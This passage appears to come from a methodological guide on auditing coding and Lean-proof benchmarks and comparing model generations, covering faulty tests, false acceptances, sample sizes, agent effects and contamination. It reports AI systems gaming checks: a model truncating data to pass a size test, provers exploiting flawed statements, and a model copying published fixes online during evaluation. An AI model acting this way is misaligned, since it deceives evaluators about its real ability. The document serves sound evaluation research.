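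Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the suspect tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass, so they made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches for those tasks passed. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case of the bug. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches, but the higher pass rate on flagged tasks suggests that many of the flags are right.

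On old tasks, over-strict tests also favour systems that have memorised a required detail the task doesn't mention, as GPT-5.2 had with `edit_only`. This advantage disappears on fresh tasks, where every system has to guess the detail.

### How Scale AI repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues rebuilt the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642 in the new version. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or removed tasks once, under its main defect.

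| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the set, but this figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 30% defect rate, because in 223 of the tasks the team changed only grading files, for example to run the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. Many of those 223 tasks may have given correct grades before the change, but some had not. In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, any correct patch also had to edit a certain example file. The grading software then could not install the hidden tests over the edited file, so the patch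 failed.

The last round of repair began with two automatic audits. The first compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and the second examined failed runs from four strong systems. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, about two hours per task, and found no valid defect in 45 tasks. The second audit caught 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some defects become visible only when a capable system writes a sensible solution that fails the tests.

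The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions. The instructions had to mention every behaviour the tests checked, but not how to implement it. If the tests were wrong, the engineers usually removed the task. To validate an edit, the team gave the new instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This blind re-implementation is the strongest evidence in any of these audits that a task is fair.

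On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. Some accepted solutions may still be wrong, because the engineers wrote almost no new tests and the audit of runs covered only failures. The engineers removed 33 tasks whose tests they found too weak, including another flipt task that a cache storing nothing would have passed. Any weak tests they missed would still be in the set and would help to produce a score near 100%.

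### Wrong patches that pass

Finding false acceptances requires examining the solutions that passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the reference patch. One task was to make a plotting library handle missing values in *x* and *y*. The original test left out both values at once, so a patch that crashed when only *x* was missing had passed. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. They also found that the grading software often misread the test logs, in one case treating the sentence "Tests altering of the primary key." as a test name. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong patches that leaderboards had counted as passing.

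SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran each project's full test suite on 877 accepted patches from three systems, and 68 (7.8%) failed. Their tool PatchDiff, which generates tests that give different results for a patch and the reference patch, found such tests for 260 patches (29.6%). Because a difference is not necessarily an error, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. From that sample, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate pass rates by roughly six points.

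In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a more aggressive method. A model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The top system on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place, while the system behind it lost only 12 points and took the lead. Two systems with nearly equal pass rates can evidently have quite different shares of wrong solutions.

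Adding tests can never raise the pass rate on the same patches, so a lower score proves nothing unless the new tests are fair. Yu, Cao and colleagues reviewed their own tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the results.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task description instead. An agent lists what the description requires, looks for a requirement that the submitted solution may have missed, and writes a test for it. The reference patch must pass the test. If the submitted solution fails, a second agent decides whether the description asked for that behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, this process refuted 61 of 805 accepted solutions (7.6%) from GPT-5.6 Sol.

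These studies' estimates of the share of accepted solutions that are wrong range from about 8% to 20% for the same 500 tasks. The studies used different systems and different standards of proof, so the estimates cannot show whether the share has changed over time.

### Newer tasks do not have better tests

Yao and colleagues also audited newer and harder sets:

| Set | Accepted solutions | Refuted (%) |
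|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original public part | 751 | 29.2 |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5 |

DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch in 2026, with tests written by hand to accept any correct solution. It is the freshest of the three sets and had the highest share of refuted solutions. Its tasks are long and detailed, so there are more requirements that a system can miss or a test writer can forget to check.

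Reading the tests gives the opposite impression. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to score the official tests of several sets on how much they check and whether they demand a particular implementation. The model approved the tests for 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, but only 461 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. DeepSWE's tests may well be fairer to correct solutions and still miss many wrong ones, which a builder who relies on a model's reading of the tests would not discover.

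Harder tasks don't come with stronger tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues' extra tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on the easier SWE-Bench Verified.

Most of this evidence concerns fixed task sets. Collections mined monthly, such as SWE-rebench, get less human review than SWE-bench Verified did, so there is little reason to expect their tests to be better.

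### Defects in formal statements

The largest audit of Lean task sets is *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, from June 2026. It covers 10,318 statements from 13 published versions of five sets. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the checker also produced a machine-checked certificate that the statement was defective, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

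These numbers do not give a defect rate. The 13 versions overlap, so one faulty statement may appear in several of them. Also, half of the certified defects are of one type in a single version of ProverBench, where the files declare unproved claims as axioms, which a system could cite without proving them.

Many of the other warnings come from Lean's conventions, which can make a formal statement mean something different from what it appears to mean. For example, Lean gives 2/0 the value 0 to avoid undefined expressions, and for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is also 0.

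The auditors corrected by hand 20 statements with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which had no proof. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Such defects lower scores by adding impossible tasks. Other defects make a task too easy, as when the Lean version requires a proof of an inequality but omits the question of when the two sides are equal. The auditors found lower pass rates on a version of ProofNet that restores such missing parts than on ProofNet itself. A set can contain both kinds of defect, and their effects can partly cancel, so a plausible average score does not show that the statements are sound.

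A formal statement can be wrong even when it matches its source. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of open problems in Lean, separates mistranslations from cases where the source leaves something out or does not express what its author meant. Attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question needed several extra conditions. Mathematicians often leave out trivial exceptions, which a Lean statement has to include. The maintainers regularly run AI systems on the collection, partly to find statements that need revision.

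AI review alone is not enough to catch these errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports that three wrong statements survived several rounds of an AI agent's own checks. The agent kept restructuring its proofs without questioning the statements, until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that the statement be checked again if proof attempts repeatedly fail. In the Lean audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of known mismatches between informal and formal versions, but three quarters of its flags were false alarms.

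Lean can also accept a proof that its kernel never checked. Before version 4.20, a bug in the `apply?` tactic let it report success without a verified theorem, and at least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The `native_decide` tactic is a milder risk, because it requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. An evaluator should use a patched version, forbid such tactics and list the axioms that each accepted proof uses.

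### What these errors do to a pass rate

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system truly solves, *r* the share of its right solutions that the check rejects, and *a* the share of its wrong solutions that the check accepts. Its pass rate is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

The unintended share, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, is

(1 − *p*)*a* / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

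With *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, three systems of different skill would get these results:

| Truly solved (*p*) | Pass rate | Accepted but wrong, share of all tasks | Accepted but wrong, share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 11% |
| 70% | 59% | 3% | 5% |
| 90% | 73% | 1% | 1.4% |

The check has the same error rates in every row, so a wrong solution is equally likely to pass whichever system produced it. The unintended share for the strongest system is one-eighth of that for the weakest because the strongest system produces fewer wrong solutions.

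This matters for any claim that a new generation of systems cheats or cuts corners less. If the older system has an unintended share of 11% and the newer one 1.4%, users of the newer system get fewer bad patches. But these figures are not evidence that the newer system behaves any better when it cannot solve a task. To test that, an evaluator has to compare *a*, the rate at which wrong solutions pass. Even a large increase in *a* can go unnoticed. If the strongest system's wrong solutions passed 30% of the time instead of 10%, its unintended share would be 4%, still well below the older system's 11%.

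Pass rates also understate the difference in skill. The formula can be rewritten as *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*), so every difference in *p* shrinks by the factor 1 − *r* − *a*, here 0.7. The 40-point difference between the first and last rows appears as 28 points. If an audit supplies *r* and *a*, an evaluator can recover the true rate from

*p* = (pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*).

This works only if the audit measured *r* and *a* for the system in question, because both can differ between systems.

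### Why wrong solutions may pass more often as systems improve

The tasks that a stronger system still gets wrong are mostly hard, and its attempts at them are likely to be nearly right, missing a case that the tests may not cover either. Its *a* could then be higher than a weaker system's even if both work in the same way.

Search adds to this. Wu, Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment in which two models wrote patches and then revised them against visible, automatically generated tests. The researchers then ran tests the models had not seen.

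| Model | Passed visible tests before revision | Of those, failed unseen tests | Passed visible tests after revision | Of those, failed unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The percentages changed little, but the net changes are more worrying. Each model gained 22 passing patches, while the number of wrong patches among those that passed rose by 14 for one model and 13 for the other. These results come from old models and one way of revising patches, and a benchmark's hidden tests don't give such feedback. However, a system that guesses well what the hidden tests will check can still exploit them.

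Proof tasks have no hidden check. A prover can run Lean after every attempt, so it can search for a flaw in the formal statement as easily as for a real proof. If it has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in one attempt, its chance over 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A newer system allowed more attempts would therefore prove more flawed statements than an older one, even if both chose their attempts in the same way.

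### Measuring unintended solutions

To estimate *a*, an evaluator needs to know how many wrong solutions there were in total, including those the check rejected. Auditing only the accepted ones gives the unintended share. It is tempting to count every rejected solution as wrong, but that biases the comparison. Suppose the systems with *p* = 50% and *p* = 90% each attempt 200 tasks:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
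|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 90 | 18 |
| Right solutions rejected | 20 | 36 |
| True *a* | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate if every rejected solution counts as wrong | 8.3% | 3.6% |

Two thirds of the stronger system's rejected solutions are correct. Counting them as wrong makes the system look far less prone to unintended solutions than it is, so the evaluator also has to audit a sample of rejected solutions.

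TestJack is the most developed tool for auditing accepted solutions. Based on its reported savings, the full audit cost about $9 per accepted solution on the newer sets. A cheaper variant audits a few solutions per task and reruns the resulting tests on all the others. It cost 85% less and found 72% of the solutions that the full audit refuted, but the full audit agreed with only half of the variant's refutations. The variant can therefore help find suspicious solutions, but it should not be used for the final count.

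When a task description only implies a requirement and most models skip it, Yao and colleagues' rule in TestJack is to blame the description and not refute the solutions. That is reasonable, but it makes the verdict on one system depend on which others are in the comparison. This matters when the systems come from different generations, because adding several newer models that meet the requirement could turn an older model's accepted solution into a refuted one. The evaluator should decide once, for all systems together, which requirements count.

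An unintended solution may also be an honest mistake. In one DeepSWE task, a patch failed only when a program assigned a list's own elements back to it in reverse order. In another, the tests checked that compressed data was smaller than a reference value, and the model met that limit by cutting off the end of the data, which made the file impossible to open. Both solutions passed the tests, and both count towards *a*. An evaluator who wants to know how often systems game the tests has to label honest mistakes and gaming separately, preferably without knowing which system wrote each patch.

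Strong systems produce few wrong solutions from which to estimate *a*. In a monthly set of 60 tasks, a system that truly solves 90% produces about six. At *a* = 0.1, fewer than one of those six would pass on average, so the evaluator would have to pool many months or add harder tasks to estimate *a*.

### Checking a month's tasks within the month

Fresh tasks lose their value as new systems come out. The SWE-Bench Pro repair took two hours of engineers' time per flagged task, and at that pace a large collection would be out of date before anyone finished checking it. *Benchmarks as Software* observes that most audits clean a task set once, shrinking it, and do not repair it later.

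Running the systems first avoids much of the conflict between keeping tasks unseen and checking them. A task has to be unseen when a system attempts it, but people can examine the tests afterwards if the evaluator has saved every output. Dropping a task, or loosening or adding a test, only requires grading the saved outputs again, while changing the instructions requires a new run. Scale AI's policy of editing instructions and leaving tests alone therefore suits a fixed set better than a monthly one. For a monthly set, discarding a task with unclear instructions is usually less work than repairing it.

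For a batch of 100 new repair tasks, a schedule could look like this:

| Days | Repair tasks | Proof tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Confirm that the reference patch passes, an empty patch fails, and repeated runs agree | Run automatic checkers; try to disprove each statement and to derive a contradiction from its assumptions |
| 4–6 | Have two models from different developers flag over-strict tests | Have a model compare each formal statement with its source |
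| 7–12 | Run every system and save all outputs | Run every system and save all proofs |
| 13–20 | Engineers judge the flagged tasks | A mathematician who did not write the statements reads all of them |
| 21–26 | Audit equal samples of accepted and rejected solutions from each system | Read unusually short proofs, and recheck statements that no system proved |
| 27–30 | Drop or correct faulty tasks for every system, regrade, and publish both scores | The same |

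If the judge models flag tasks at the rates Aggarwal and Hu found, engineers would have 23 to 35 tasks to examine. At two hours each, that is 46 to 70 hours, or about a week for two people. The judge models also receive the hidden tests, so the evaluator should use a service that does not keep them for training.

Before seeing any scores, the evaluator should set the criteria for dropping a task. Otherwise, they can easily examine a favoured system's failures more closely than its successes and find good reasons to drop the tasks it failed. Hiding the systems' names from the people who judge the tasks also helps. Publishing the scores from before and after the corrections shows readers how much the corrections change the ranking.

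## Running and reporting a comparison between generations of systems

Even with good tasks, a newer system can look better without being more capable if the evaluator picks the measure after seeing the scores or gives that system better software and more attempts.

### Fixing the question first

To test whether a newer system is better, an evaluator needs a question that names the systems, the tasks, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. For example, one could ask whether Claude Fable 5.1's solve rate on the September and October repair tasks is at least 5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5's, with the same agent and one attempt per task. Jarmak recommends choosing the difference that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for the newer system, and checking beforehand that the planned run could detect it. If it could not, the evaluator should narrow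 the claim or give no verdict.

The plan should also name one main comparison. Five systems make ten pairs, and even if all five were equally good, at least one pair would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level more than a quarter of the time. An evaluator who wants to test all ten pairs has to apply a stricter threshold to each.

When a system fails the entry check in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests memory in coding agents, it stays in the planned analysis and counts as showing no evidence of a difference. Removing it would make the threshold for the remaining comparisons easier to meet.

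Every system should then attempt the same tasks from a common time window. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Even such small omissions matter, since a system that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 14 points either way. Comparing two systems takes more tasks, because both scores are uncertain. If each system attempts different tasks, the number each one needs is about

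*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the pass rate and *d* the difference to detect. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a 5-point difference near a 50% pass rate, that comes to about 1,570 tasks per system.

When both systems attempt the same tasks, those that both solve or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only the share on which they disagree, *D*, adds noise:

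*n* = 7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*².

Suppose the newer system alone solves 12.5% of the tasks and the older one alone solves 7.5%. They disagree on 20%, and detecting the 5-point difference takes about 620 tasks. The table gives the results for other sizes, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Margin of error for one system | Detectable difference, separate tasks | Detectable difference, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
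| 50 | 14 | 28 | 16 |
| 110 | 9 | 19 | 12 |
| 300 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 620 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,570 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The last column assumes 20% disagreement, which an evaluator should check in a pilot run. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two video question-answering methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions (17.5%), so the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points. Other pairs of methods disagreed on as few as 2.5% of the questions, which made much smaller gaps detectable.

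For small sets, the formula is too optimistic. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, measures how likely a fair coin would be to split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the two systems did. The smallest result that can reach significance is six disagreements that all favour one system, which on 48 tasks is a gap of 12.5 points, as *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates. Real systems usually each solve some tasks that the other fails, and in simulations based on actual disagreements, 80% power required a gap of 20.7 points.

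Even the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are too few to rank close competitors. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied McNemar's test to each neighbouring pair in the benchmark's top thirty and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

Tasks from the same project also provide less information than unrelated ones, because a system that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating uncertainty from groups of related questions. If each project supplies ten tasks, and the differences between the systems have a correlation of 0.1 within projects, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 620 to nearly 1,200.

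Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations. Standard calculators need care with paired data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that a common way of adjusting their output is off by about a factor of two when the systems are close.

### What monthly sets can detect

A paired comparison on the SWE-rebench leaderboard's 57 tasks for February 2026 could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points or more. That is enough to detect a large jump between generations, but not to rank systems released within a few months of each other. An evaluator collecting 57 tasks a month would need 11 months to reach 620 tasks and more than two years to reach 1,570.

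Nebius has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a set of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, which lowers the detectable gap to about 12 points. The full collection of 860 tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point gap, but it goes back to early 2025, so recent systems may have trained on many of the fixes.

Pooling tasks from several months makes a comparison more precise but delays it. Every task must postdate the newest system's cutoff, so an 11-month pool takes until at least 11 months after that cutoff to complete, and the system's successor could easily be out by then. If the pooled scores come from separate monthly runs, they also reflect any changes to the agent or prompts between runs. Running every system on the whole pool at the end avoids this, provided the older systems are still available.

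Collecting tasks from more projects and languages shortens the wait, but it also changes what the score measures, since a pool in six languages is a different test from one in Python alone. At the $5 per task that Li and colleagues report, 620 tasks would cost about $3,100 in model fees, not including the work of checking the tests.

### Agent software and budgets

A model's score depends on the agent that runs it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model, with two agents on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and 34.9% with the other. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three agents on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points, but both models solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for variation. Inkling's score ranged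 from 84.1% to 91.6%.

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all with the same plain agent. SWE-bench's maintainers do this on part of their official leaderboard. They number the agent's versions and make only general fixes, without tuning it for higher scores. A shared agent still may not suit every generation equally, because developers train newer models to work with newer tools, and older models may handle those tools badly.

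Running both models with both agents shows how much this matters. In this invented example, the agents date from the same years as the models:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 40% | 44% |
| 2026 model | 50% | 62% |

Replacing both the old model and the old agent raises the score by 22 points. The newer model accounts for 10 of those points if both models use the old agent and 18 if both use the new one. Because the model's contribution depends on the agent, the evaluator should report all four scores. A buyer choosing between complete products may care only about the 22-point improvement.

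A model does not always score best with its developer's own agent. With Nebius's simple agent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% of the February tasks at $1.12 each. Claude Code with the same model solved 58.4% at $4.91 each. Nebius notes that products like Claude Code sometimes stop to ask a question, which ends an unattended run without a patch.

The evaluator also has to set limits on time, steps and spending. The same limit can hold back one system without affecting another. In Dan and colleagues' tests, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs on 642 tasks hit the 50-minute limit, though 65 of those still passed. Equal limits are a sensible default, but the evaluator should report how often each system reached them and how much its runs cost.

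The number of attempts also affects the results. DeepSWE-preview, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. For repair tasks, the 52.9% figure overstates how useful the system is, because a user without the hidden tests would not know which of the five patches to keep. For proof tasks, solving a task at least once is a fair measure because Lean can identify the valid proof, but every system must get the same number of attempts.

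### Repeating the runs

In one of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, because of a large advantage on a single task. After three runs of each, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared. Jarmak treats three runs as the minimum.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running each of their configurations ten times on all 500 Verified tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. A published gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be chance.

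Some systems are much less consistent than others. On the 57 February tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 in all five runs and 6 in only some, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 in all five and 18 in only some.

Running each system several times per task can partly make up for having too few tasks. Suppose two systems disagree on 20% of tasks in single runs, and half of the variance comes from chance within the runs. Averaging five runs reduces the variance from 0.20 to 0.10 + 0.10/5 = 0.12, which cuts the required number of tasks from about 620 to 380. No number of repeats would bring it below about 310. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between runs is usually larger than variation from the choice of questions, so repeats can help substantially.

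Repeating runs is an expensive substitute for adding tasks. At about $3 per attempt, roughly what Dan and colleagues paid, one run on 620 tasks costs $1,900 per system, while five runs on 380 tasks cost $5,700. Five runs on 57 tasks also aren't equivalent to 285 separate tasks, so the evaluator should average the runs into one score per task and then compare those scores.

Running the older system twice and comparing the results as if they came from two systems is a useful check on the whole procedure. If the analysis regularly finds a difference between the runs, its margins of error are too small or something changed from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test for changes in model behaviour.

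### Blocking access to published fixes

Fresh tasks can still leak their answers at run time. Mined repair tasks come from fixes that developers have already published, so a system with internet access can find the answer to even a week-old task. New library theorems have the same problem, because their proofs are in the library's current version.

Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. On a second run with the code host blocked, the model solved 237 of these tasks, so it could solve about two thirds of them without copying. Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance.

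They also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another group's repair of the same set, which shows the role of chance more clearly. After that group blocked code hosts and hid test material, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers in both directions.

Systems differ greatly in how often they look up code online during a test. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes a review of test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found that at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs contained a success that depended on looking up newer code.

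A newer system can seem better at solving tasks when it is only copying more published fixes. Suppose two systems would each solve 60% of the tasks unaided, but the newer one finds and copies the published fix for a random fifth of all the tasks. Copying helps only on the 40% it would otherwise fail, so its score rises by 0.2 × 40%, or 8 points, even if every task is fresh.

The evaluator should install all necessary software in advance, remove later code from the environment, and allow network connections only to the model itself. The evaluator should separately switch off web search that runs on the developer's servers, as Nebius does for Claude Code and Codex. Junie, another agent, had no such switch, so Nebius checked its runs by hand. Grading the submitted patch in a fresh copy of the project prevents other changes to the working environment from affecting the result.

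Working offline is less realistic, since programmers often look things up. But CAISI found that the most common use of the internet in its evaluations was installing packages, which the evaluator can do beforehand. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. For proof tasks, the system should still be able to search the version of the library it is using.

### Reviewing accepted solutions

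People should then review a random sample of accepted solutions without knowing which system wrote them. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how this can work. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches from five models released between 2024 and 2025. METR removed leftover debugging files and divided the work into rounds in which no issue appeared twice. It also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

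The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. After adjustment for this, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate as new models came out, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the gap shrank to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

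Many of the rejections concerned coding style, which is irrelevant to whether a solution is unintended. To judge that, reviewers need a narrower question, such as whether the patch does what the issue asks, and ideally a test that demonstrates the fault. They also need to see some rejected solutions so that the evaluator can estimate how often wrong solutions pass.

Comparing the rates of rare problems requires very large samples. Telling a 2% rate of unintended solutions from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 reviewed solutions per system. A system that solves 60% of 57 monthly tasks produces about 34 accepted solutions a month, so collecting 1,140 would take nearly three years. If reviewers found no unintended solutions among one month's 34, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. Larger differences need fewer solutions, and about 140 per system are enough to tell 5% from 15%.

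Reviewer mistakes increase these numbers further. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good solutions, rates of 2% and 4% appear as 6.9% and 8.8%, and distinguishing them requires about 3,100 solutions per system. Most monthly comparisons therefore cannot support a claim that a new generation has halved an already low rate.

### When older systems are no longer available

Leaderboards drop older models quickly. Android Developers (2026) added GPT-5.3-Codex to its Android programming benchmark in April and archived it in June, then replaced the software that runs the benchmark in July. A difference between an archived score and one from August could therefore reflect the change of model, the change of software, or both.

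Evaluators can run each outgoing system alongside its successor while both are available. If system B beats A by 8 points on one batch, and C beats B by 6 on the next, C is about 14 points ahead of A, assuming B's lead over A would have been the same on the second batch. Uncertainty grows with each comparison in the chain. If each comparison has a margin of error of 5 points, the combined margin is about 7 points for two comparisons and 10 for four.

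### Publishing the results

Readers can use results for each task to run paired tests and to recalculate scores if someone corrects a date or finds a faulty test. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page, for example, shows how often each agent solved each task across repeated runs. Full logs are even more useful. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading the logs those others had published.

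Publishing logs lets future systems be trained on the tasks and solutions. An evaluator who wants to reuse the tasks can release the results under coded task names and publish full logs for only a sample of the tasks.

For a reader to judge the comparison, the report must state:

- the main question, the measure and the smallest difference of interest, with the date when the evaluator fixed them;
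- each system's exact version, training cutoff and run dates, and where the cutoff comes from;
- the number of tasks and projects, the dates of the issues and fixes, and any tasks left out, with reasons;
- the agent version, prompts, tools, and limits on time, steps, spending and attempts, including any differences between systems;
- what the systems could reach on the network and in the stored code, and how the evaluator checked;
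- the number of runs per task and how the score combines them;
- the difference between the systems with its margin of error, how many tasks only one of them solved, and the smallest difference the run could reliably detect;
- how many accepted and rejected solutions people reviewed, what they knew about the source, and what they found;
- where to find the result for each task.
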